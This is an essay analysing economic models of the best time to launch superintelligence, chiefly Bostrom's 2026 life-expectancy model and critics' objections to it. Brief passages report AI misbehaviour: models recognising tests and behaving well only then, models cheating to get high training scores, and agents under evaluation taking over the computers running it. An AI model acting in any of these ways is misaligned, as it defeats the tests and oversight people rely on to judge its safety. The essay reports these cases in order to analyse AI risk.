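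### Waiting to learn about the danger

A delay may be valuable even if it does not make the AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is before they launch it. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. Houlden makes the same point about extinction. A government that waits now can still launch next year, but it cannot undo a launch that kills everyone. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

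Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being a dangerous kind that would cause extinction half the time and a 90% chance of being harmless, so the launch risk is 5%. A year of testing will reveal which kind it is but cannot change it. On Jones's figures for γ at 2 and halved mortality, a world without AI is worth about 71% as much as a successful launch. The planner would therefore keep a dangerous system switched off, since launching it offers only a 50% chance of success. An immediate launch has an expected value of 95% of a success. Testing first raises this to 90% + 10% × 71%, or about 97%, before subtracting the loss from delay. That gain of about two percentage points exceeds the loss of about 0.6 points from a year's delay at this launch risk, so waiting is better.

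The gain depends on whether the test could change the decision. The information is worth nothing if the planner would launch even a dangerous system, or if competitors would launch it anyway. A test that catches only half of the dangerous systems is worth about one point instead of two, which would still narrowly justify the delay. Tests may catch fewer than half if models can recognise them, as Astra sometimes did.

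People may also learn more by using AI than by waiting, as Barnett argued from the history of aircraft and anaesthesia. If harms are reversible and appear only in use, a limited early release will reveal them sooner. Option value therefore supports delay most strongly when laboratory tests can detect a danger that would be irreversible after launch.

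## Bostrom's 2026 model: the life expectancy of people alive today

In Jones's model, a planner accepts far more extinction risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom starts with longer lives as the only benefit. He looks for the launch date that would maximize the average life expectancy of people alive today, then adds other considerations one at a time.

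Bostrom rejects the comparison, made by some critics of AI companies, between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He argues that people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone now alive will die if nothing changes, most of them within a few decades. He makes the same argument in reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI.

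Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Waiting a while may be worthwhile if a better surgeon will soon be available.

The analogy fits one person's prospects better than humanity's. When a patient dies in surgery, other people survive, but a failed launch might kill everyone. Many objections to the paper start from this difference.

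### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

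(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

A risk below the threshold means only that launching raises the average lifespan. At a launch risk of 90%, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140, even though everyone dies at once in nine cases out of ten. When a reader took the model to imply that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so would be highly misleading, because the comparison leaves out many things that matter. One of these is the option of launching later, which Jones's limits also leave out.

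The 97% threshold also depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Another reader doubted that everyone would get the new treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would still rise enough to put the threshold at 77%, but the other nine would risk their lives without gaining any years.

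The model assumes that failure kills everyone. Bostrom points out that people might survive the launch of a misaligned system, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. Several readers feared instead that a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose that one failure in ten gave people lives as long as success would, but as bad as those lives would have been good. The threshold would then fall to 88%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but the model cannot represent them because it gives every failure a value of zero.

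### The best date to launch

Bostrom next lets people wait while safety work continues. Before the launch, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, m0, of 1/40 or 2.5%. After a successful launch it falls to m1, which is 1/1,400. The launch risk falls as in Binder's model, to p0 × e^(−rt) after t years. People alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

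The first term is the time people alive today can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years they can expect to live after a success.

Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as the launch risk is above

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and the best wait is the time the risk takes to fall to that level:

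t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

This condition is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses an individual's chance of dying rather than humanity's. The yearly loss from waiting is therefore 2.5% instead of something like Ord's 0.09%, so the best waits are much shorter.

Suppose a year of work removes 20% of the launch risk, so r is about 0.223 and p* is about 9.8%. Launching immediately is best if the launch risk is below p*. With a launch risk of 20%, the best wait is about 3.2 years, compared with 17 years in Binder's model when the background risk is 0.1%. The table, calculated from Bostrom's formula, shows how life expectancy changes with the length of the wait.

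| Wait before launch | Remaining life if the risk today is 20% | Remaining life if the risk today is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 years | 1,330 years |
| 1 year | 1,148 years | 1,312 years |
| 3 years | 1,169 years | 1,268 years |
| 10 years | 1,076 years | 1,093 years |

At a launch risk of 20%, waiting one year adds about 28 years to the average person's life expectancy. That is more than half of the largest gain possible from any delay, and waiting ten years is worse than not waiting at all. At a launch risk of 5%, waiting one year reduces life expectancy by about 18 years.

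Bostrom calculated the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress. The table gives some of his results, plus a row for 20% progress calculated from his formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
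| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when the launch risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. Very fast progress removes most of the danger after a short wait, while very slow progress adds too little safety to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. For example, if the launch risk is 50% and a year of safety work reduces it by 1% of its value, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But the 2.5% of people who die in that year lose a 50% chance of a very long life, which is equivalent to about 1.2 percentage points of risk.

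One of Bostrom's published figures is wrong. For a launch risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, he lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31 years.

People who recalculate the best wait every year still arrive at the original launch date, because safety improves in the meantime. In the example with 20% risk, the risk falls to 16% after a year, and the best remaining wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.2. A reader of the paper had objected that the launch would never come, because the model counts only those alive at the time and so would give the same three-year wait every year. That would be true if safety made no progress.

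Readers also called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one suggested that a figure of a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. A million years would push the launch-or-never threshold close to 100%, but it would hardly change the best launch date. In the example, p* would rise from 9.8% to 10.1%, and the best wait at 20% would fall from 3.2 years to 3.1. This is because a longer life expectancy after a successful launch increases the loss from dying before the launch and the loss from dying in it by almost the same proportion.

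The best launch date is later if success adds far fewer years of life. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait at a 20% risk would be about eight years. Even at a 5% risk, waiting one year would be very slightly better than launching now. Waiting is more worthwhile in this case because the year people live while they wait is a noticeable part of what they stand to gain.

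### How many people die during the wait

The model overstates deaths in the first years. A constant 2.5% annual chance of dying fits an average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own daily death count gives about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The difference is too large for other catastrophes to explain, since Ord's background risk adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

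Bostrom does not test this input against current death rates. Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in his formula, while keeping progress at 20%, gives the following results.

| | Yearly chance of dying 2.5% | Yearly chance of dying 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk above which some waiting pays | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| Launch risk above which a full year pays | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| Effect of a one-year wait at a 20% risk | 28 years gained | 48 years gained |
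| Effect of a one-year wait at a 5% risk | 18 years lost | 5 years gained |

The first two rows differ because the launch risk keeps falling during the year, so the last months of waiting are worth less than the first. At a 5% launch risk, the correction alone reverses the conclusion about a one-year delay.

The correction holds for a year or a few years, but not for decades. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so they get older as a group and a larger share of them dies each year. If their yearly chance of dying stayed at 0.76%, they would live another 130 years on average even without AI, which is absurd.

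A more realistic annual death rate would start at 0.76% and rise. If it rises steadily and the average remaining life stays at 40 years, the rate passes 2.5% after about 28 years. With a 20% launch risk, the best wait is then about 6.5 years, roughly twice Bostrom's 3.2. A constant 2.5% is a reasonable average over a lifetime, but it is about three times too high for deciding whether to wait through the next year.

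Anything else that kept people alive until the launch would reduce the harm of waiting. Several readers mentioned cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay might still benefit from the launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a later launch. He thought there was some chance that existing preservation methods were good enough, but hardly anyone uses them, so they would currently save few of the people who die each year.

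### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next discounts later years of life by 3% a year, to represent people who care less about the distant future. A successful launch is then worth about 33 years of present life instead of 1,400, and life without superintelligence is worth 18 years instead of 40. The launch-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%.

Discounting has much less effect on the best date. In the example with 20% risk and 20% progress, it raises the best wait from 3.2 years to 3.7, and a discount rate of 5% raises it only to 4.0. Waiting becomes slightly more attractive because the year of life that people gain by waiting matters more when compared with 33 years than with 1,400.

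Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good as a year now, the best wait at a 3% discount rate falls from 3.7 years to 1.5. Each year of waiting replaces a much better year with an ordinary one, and discounting reduces the value of the better years that come later. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life hardly matters, because the better years all still arrive, only slightly later. The best wait is then 3.1 years.

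As Bostrom points out, discounting can therefore favor either a longer or a shorter wait. If life after the launch is no better than now, impatient people should wait longer, because they care most about surviving the next few years. If it is much better, they should launch sooner, because they want the better life quickly. By his formula, discounting in this example starts to favor an earlier launch when life after the launch is only about 11% better. If safety progress is slow, the improvement has to be much larger.

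At a 3% discount rate and 20% annual safety progress, launching immediately can be best only if the launch risk is at most 19.8%, no matter how good life becomes afterwards. Above that level, a short wait makes the launch safer by enough to outweigh the risk of dying during the wait and the discounting of later benefits.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for risk aversion. In the earlier versions, 1,400 years of life are 35 times as valuable as 40, yet few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He therefore raises the expected number of life years, adjusted for quality and discounting, to the power 1 − γ. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. Someone with 40 years left would then refuse the coin toss unless winning left them with at least 102 years.

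Caution of this kind favours waiting, because a failed launch leaves people with almost no further life, and the first additional years count most. In the example where life is twice as good, it lengthens the best wait from 1.5 years to 2.7. It also gives some odd results, such as a recommended wait of three days when the launch risk is 20% and safety work makes almost no progress. This happens because the formula counts only future years, so an immediate failure scores exactly zero, and even a few more days of life before the failure are a large relative improvement.

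Bostrom's tables skip progress of 20% a year. Applying his formulas to that case gives these waits:

| Version of the model | Best wait at a 20% launch risk | Best wait at a 50% launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 3% discounting | 3.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 1.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 4 months | 4.4 years |
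| 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion | 2.7 years | 6.5 years |

At a launch risk of 20%, waiting a full year is better than launching now in every version except the one in which life becomes ten times as good. At a risk of 5%, waiting that long is worse in every version.

These results again use a yearly chance of dying of 2.5%. Correcting it to 0.76% matters less when the launch brings a much better life, because part of the loss from waiting then comes from postponing that life, which also affects people who survive the delay. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, some waiting is worthwhile if the launch risk is above 14% using the 2.5% figure, or above 8.5% using 0.76%. Without discounting, the correction lowers this threshold from 9.8% to 3%.

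### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

Many of the paper's critics accept its mathematics but object to Bostrom's version of the person-affecting view, which counts only how long and how well people now alive will live. One reader of the forum version objected that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reader added that in the surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner chooses the date of the operation without considering the patient's own preferences.

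Bostrom replied that he sees this standpoint as one part of a more plausible view, not as the correct standpoint or the one he would endorse all things considered. He compared it to a party in the parliament of moral theories that he had proposed earlier, and thinks it is worth finding out what it implies. He added that the surgical patient presumably does make the final decision, and that a calculation can inform the choice without settling who should make it. On the subject of a world people understand, he said that most technology already baffles most people and that AI might explain it better.

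Bostrom also discusses concern for family. Grandparents might accept a later launch than is best for them for the sake of their grandchildren, who lose less by waiting. But younger people might accept an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and Bostrom guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only affection between people who are already alive and leaves out his concern for future generations.

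Bostrom answered that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. Omitting this wish is convenient for modeling, but it leaves a gap even on the person-affecting view. If living people want humanity to continue, extinction would frustrate that wish as well as end their lives.

The size of the gap depends on how much people value humanity's survival. If each person values it as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, the launch-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 49%. With Bostrom's death rate, a one-year wait at a 5% launch risk is still slightly worse than launching immediately, because people would have to value humanity's survival at about 1,800 years of their own lives for waiting to be better. At the actual death rate, waiting is better even if they place no value on humanity's survival.

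Another reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with 20% risk and 20% progress, that sacrifice would allow a wait of about 11 years instead of 3.2, which would cut the risk at launch from 9.8% to 1.7%. Fairly modest concern for the future can therefore change the best launch date by years. It has less effect on whether to wait one year, because at a 20% risk, waiting is already better for people who care only about their own life expectancy.

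Readers disagreed about how strong this concern is. One argued that it must be weak, since birth rates are falling, politicians argue mainly about the interests of living voters, and most people in one survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. A critic of the paper answered that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on long-term problems, and often leave debts to the next generation.

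The critic was right that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The behaviour in dispute doesn't show indifference, but it also doesn't show that people would give up many years of their own lives to keep humanity going. Nobody seems to have asked them about that trade-off directly.

The same critic called the standard "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The launch-or-never model does favor such gambles. If a medieval king had been offered a 5% chance of 1,400 more years of life for everyone and a 95% chance of extinction, accepting would have raised his subjects' life expectancy. On a strict person-affecting view, he would have wronged none of us, because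 we would never have existed. Most people alive today are probably glad that no one made that choice, which is a strong reason not to rely on the standard alone.

Bostrom answered that public decisions usually rest on an even narrower standard, because voters and governments care little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. This is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that counting only the people now alive is a good guide to a decision that could end humanity. The critic complained that Bostrom often writes as if it were. For example, his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that the analogy depends on leaving out future people.

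### A certain loss and an equal gamble

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. One reader noticed that this makes two very different choices equivalent in the launch-or-never model, because life expectancy is the same in both. In the first, everyone faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of a very long life. In the second, which almost everyone would find monstrous, the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives.

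The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than the certain killing. The killing leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild, while the gamble will probably leave nobody, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the killing. The reader concluded that if the killing is unacceptable, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom gave three answers. First, the simple model concerns life expectancy and does not show what is acceptable. Second, killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. Third, a lottery would give everyone an equal chance but leave a few people with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

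As the reader pointed out, the first answer does not apply to the timing model, because people there still launch with some risk remaining. With 20% progress, they launch when the risk is 9.8%, which reduces life expectancy as much as killing about 800 million people for certain. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 5% a year, they launch when it is still 32%. The second answer has some force when applied to a person who merely fails to stop a technology, but much less when applied to developers who choose the launch date, since they know they are imposing the risk.

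The third answer explains why the two choices can feel so different, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a launch that kills everyone is equal only because nobody is left. The objection doesn't change the best launch dates for someone who cares only about life expectancy. It gives everyone else a reason to wait longer, until the risk is low enough that they would accept the equivalent number of certain deaths.

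### Consent

Häggström makes a similar complaint, doubting that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is guessing about public opinion, and people's answers might depend on their age and whether they believe the offer. But if he is right, anyone who launches at the dates in Bostrom's tables would be overruling the people whose interests the tables measure.

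He considers the reply that people are confused about their own interests, and that a launch would give them what they would want if they thought it through. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives along with a 95% chance that everyone is killed. The 95% figure comes from the most extreme case in Bostrom's results, where safety work makes no progress and waiting can never help. With a 3% discount rate, the answer in that case changes from launching immediately to never launching.

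Häggström's own standard is informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom's remark about the surgical patient partly addresses this objection, since it separates working out the trade-offs from deciding who should choose. But unlike a patient, who can refuse an operation, nobody could opt out of a launch, so even a majority vote would impose the risk on everyone who voted against it.

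Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a defence against critics who call the conclusions reckless. Bostrom can say that he only calculated what one moral view implies, while readers remember the surgery analogy and the case for speed. When a reader of the forum version predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom conceded that it was plausible. He added that the same was true of much of his other writing and that he had no particular talent for staying on message.

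## Bostrom's two-stage model: which year is delayed, and for whom

The calculations so far assume that people could launch AGI today and that safety research removes the same share of the risk every year. But nobody can launch AGI yet, and research may go faster once there is a real system to study. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases in the second half of his 2026 paper. Phase 1 runs from now until someone could first deploy AGI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that date and large-scale deployment. A year of delay may improve safety much more in one phase than in the other.

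### Why a later year may be worth more

During phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know which algorithms AGI will use, so Bostrom assumes moderate progress. Once AGI exists, they can search the actual system for failures, raise its abilities slowly while watching it, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls the resulting jump in progress a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow again as researchers use up the easier problems, and divides phase 2 into four subphases:

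- 2a lasts weeks or months and brings very rapid progress.
- 2b lasts about a year, with progress slower than in 2a but still fast.
- 2c lasts several years, with progress at roughly the phase 1 rate.
- 2d continues indefinitely, with very slow progress that comes from fundamental research or entirely new designs.

Suppose a year of phase 1 removes 10% of the launch risk and the first year of a pause removes 50%. These rates are invented for illustration. The last column of the table applies the rule for one more year, with a yearly loss of 0.76%.

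| Launch risk when AGI arrives | Removed by an extra year of phase 1 | Removed by the first year of a pause | Fall needed to justify a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 10 points | 0.62 to 0.68 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.73 to 0.74 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.75 to 0.76 points |

An extra year of phase 1 is worthwhile only if the launch risk is above about 7%, the same threshold as before, but the first year of a pause is worthwhile above about 1.5%. At a launch risk of 5%, a year's delay is therefore a mistake in phase 1 but clearly worthwhile as a pause.

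Later years of the pause are worth much less than the first. If the launch risk starts at 20%, safety work halves it in the first year, and progress then returns to 10% a year, the second year lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%. The pause should end after the first year at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, but last about five years at the actual rate of 0.76%.

Bostrom's results cover eight scenarios, in which phase 1 lasts 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. They include 3% discounting, a better life after a successful launch and some risk aversion. For a wide range of launch risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

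Forecasters' estimates of the length of phase 1 vary almost as widely as the scenarios do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Speeding up in order to pause

If a year of pause reduces risk more than a year of phase 1, it may make sense to reach AGI a year earlier and then pause for a year. Suppose that AGI would arrive with a launch risk of 20% and that companies would launch it immediately. If they reached AGI a year earlier, they would miss a year of phase 1 research, and the launch risk would be 22.2%. A one-year pause would then halve it to 11.1%. The launch happens on the same date in both cases, so the lower risk involves no extra deaths from delay.

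When Bostrom lets people choose the length of both phases, the best launch date is often earlier than the default. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one result, phase 1 would last five years by default, but the best launch comes after 1.3 years, including any pause.

In this version of the model, people can shorten phase 1 to nothing, which makes AGI available immediately. No one could do that in reality, and Bostrom thinks the length of phase 1 is hard to change because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competition.

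The case for speeding up phase 1 is weaker if the pause would happen anyway. In the example, launching after the full phase 1 and a one-year pause carries a 10% risk. Finishing phase 1 a year early brings the launch forward by a year but raises the risk to 11.1%. At the actual death rate, a year's delay is as bad as about 0.7 points of added risk, so speeding up is the wrong choice. At Bostrom's rate, it is as bad as about 2.3 points, so speeding up is right. Speeding up is also slightly better at the actual rate if people discount the future by 3% a year and expect life to be twice as good after the launch. The advice to hurry through phase 1 therefore depends much more on Bostrom's other assumptions than the advice to pause does.

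### When death rates change

Bostrom also considers what happens if people's chance of dying changes just before AGI is ready. Systems slightly short of AGI could help people make new biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones or destabilise politics, and might raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. Each of these would make waiting more dangerous and shorten the best pause. In the example with a 20% launch risk, doubling the yearly loss from 0.76% to about 1.5% cuts the best pause from five years to one.

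An anti-ageing treatment discovered without AGI would have the opposite effect. If people became confident that such a treatment would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would involve about five years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it. That is roughly as dangerous as waiting nine and a half years today. Most people now alive could expect to survive the wait, and Bostrom thinks they might reasonably choose it. The treatment need not exist yet, since a well-founded expectation of longer life is enough to make waiting more attractive.

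His numerical results change less than these examples suggest. If the yearly chance of dying falls from 2.5% to 0.07% when the pause begins, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically. This is partly because most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and partly because of discounting. At the 2.5% death rate, deaths and impatience together reduce the value of a later success by about 5.5% a year, and the 3% from impatience remains even if hardly anyone dies. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pauses are longer, especially if the launch risk is still high after the first few years of work. Doubling the death rate to 5% shortens the best pauses only modestly.

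Bostrom thinks that any sudden change is more likely to be for the worse, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He does not apply this caution to superintelligence, since death rates in his model fall immediately after a successful launch. He gives no probability for an anti-ageing treatment without AGI, and his main results assume that none arrives. In a reply to a reader, he said that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such medicine, and gave this as a further reason to pause as late as possible. An early pause could delay the systems that would make a longer wait safer.

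### Following test results instead of a date

Unlike the models above, Bostrom's last model assumes that people don't know the launch risk. When AGI first becomes available, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Safety work then lowers it at the rates of the four subphases, and researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current launch risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

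After the first fifth of the risk has gone, the average risk is 40%. By Bayes' rule, passing a test lowers this average to 24% and failing raises it to 64%. A single test is therefore good evidence about whether the system is terrible, but much weaker evidence about whether its risk is 10% or 20%, because systems at either level usually pass.

The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds this policy by calculating backwards from the end of the period, comparing launching with waiting longer at steps of about two and a half weeks. In most cases, the expected delay is short but greater than zero, and the launch usually comes within a year or two if the system was not very dangerous to begin with.

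Testing always yields a higher expected value than the best fixed pause, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer. The percentage gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

The model assumes that the system cannot tell when someone is testing it. If AGI instead recognised about half of its tests, as Astra does, and behaved well in those, the chance of failing a test would be only half the launch risk. Passing a first test would then lower the average risk from 40% to 34%, not to 24%. Researchers who didn't know this would trust the 24% figure and launch too early.

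Another problem with repeated testing is that a system retrained after each failure may start to pass without becoming any safer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, warns in his Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He also says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Bostrom's model assumes that a system passes more often only because its risk has fallen.

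### Who gains from an earlier date

The launch date that is best for the population as a whole isn't best for everyone in it. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. The first group is less likely to survive a long wait or has less to lose if the launch fails.

Suppose an 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying in the next year. At the rates of progress used above, an extra year of phase 1 is in her interest only if the launch risk is above about 35%. For the first year of a pause, the threshold is about 10%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting a year barely shortens his expected life, so nearly any fall in risk makes it worthwhile. At a launch risk of 20%, both would benefit from the first year of a pause, but only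 the 20-year-old would benefit from an extra year of phase 1.

What the 80-year-old can gain depends on how fast treatments reach her and whether superintelligence can end ageing. If people in her position had a steady 5% chance of dying each year, 40% would die during a ten-year rollout. Bostrom returned to the possibility of ending ageing on The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, in an episode released on 19 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that he put life expectancy after a safe launch at 1,200 to 1,400 years and called this "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". He also suggested that superintelligence could speed up biomedical discoveries and reduce other causes of early death.

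The estimate is conservative in assuming that accidents and violence stay about as common as they are now for young adults. But it is a lower bound only if AI ends ageing. IBTimes UK notes that neither the paper nor the interview includes clinical evidence that people could live so long.

Bostrom also argues for speed from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose that a tenth of the population has a 5% yearly chance of dying and everyone else a 0.3% chance. The average is 0.77%, close to the real figure. If the first group's interests count three times as much, the weighted yearly loss is about 1.5%. An extra year of phase 1 is then worthwhile only if the launch risk is above 13%, rather than 7%. For the first year of a pause, the threshold rises only from 1.5% to 3%, so prioritarianism is mainly an argument against slowing phase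 1.

Bostrom argues that the younger populations of poor countries don't give their people a reason to wait, because they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. But his argument depends on poor people sharing in the benefits. He mentions that citizens of the leading AI country might gain more than others but doesn't pursue the question. If treatments took twenty years longer to reach poor countries, many of the people whose interests supposedly justify hurrying would die before receiving them.

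The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. If they are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get priority. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less time.

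A third measure is total lifespan. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, people aged around 80 have the shortest expected lifespan, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress. This again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

The view Bostrom calls the "full cup" supports a much later launch. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. A successful launch is then worth less, although it could still make life better. The young also become the group with the most at stake, because a failed launch could take away decades they would probably otherwise have had.

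Bostrom thinks the view is plausible only because old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligent medicine might remove. Even now, many old people value more time highly. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. This is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value to the person living it. It doesn't rule out a milder view that gives the young priority, because someone can value another year at 85 highly and still agree that a 20-year-old should come first.

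Because of these differences, it matters who makes the decision. If the people in charge are young and healthy enough not to be in a hurry, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. Bostrom mentions this as one way a temporary pause could become permanent. He thinks competition would probably prevent it, unless a single company or an international body controlled the launch.

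### Whether progress will jump and anyone can still pause

Nobody has measured the safety windfall, because there has been no AGI to study. A windfall is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from testing a machine than from studying its predecessors. But AI companies build a series of models, and researchers may have to repeat much of the work for each one.

Christiano's views give the windfall some support. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. Much of the progress on control would then come late, as Bostrom assumes, but from systems that people did not yet know they could trust.

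A pause also has to be safe while it lasts. Bostrom's basic two-stage model treats an undeployed system as harmless. But in the 2026 Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover, except that they did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Someone could also steal an undeployed system. Any yearly chance of catastrophe from such a system adds to the loss from waiting. In the example, if the launch risk is 20%, the first year of a pause remains worthwhile as long as that yearly chance is below about 10%. If the launch risk is 5%, the yearly chance has to be below about 1.8%.

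Even if a pause would be safe, developers may be unable to pause because a rival could launch first. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of Bostrom's appearance on The Joe Rogan Experience, he said that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible. In the paper, he estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead. A short lead could still be useful if the safety windfall comes quickly. If the launch risk fell by 90% a year, three months would remove 44% of it, compared with 16% if it fell by 50% a year.

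Christiano's practical conclusion is the opposite of Bostrom's. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security and governance needed to stop later. Patel explains that if China stole a rapidly improving superintelligent system, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause in improving frontier algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue.

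Bostrom's model leaves out the possibility that slowing down in phase 1 makes a pause in phase 2 more likely, because it assumes people can always pause in phase 2. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and there is a 40% chance that developers manage a one-year pause. The expected risk at launch is then 16%. An extra year of phase 1 lowers it to 14.4% through ordinary research. If developers also use that year to secure their systems and reach agreements, and this raises the chance of a later pause to 70%, the expected risk falls to 11.7%. In this example, most of the value of slowing down early comes from making the later pause more likely.

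An early slowdown could also make a later pause less likely. Bostrom warns that people who pause too soon and see no benefit may refuse to pause again when it matters more. Patel similarly remarks, when introducing the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, that people who pause now still won't understand what is at stake.

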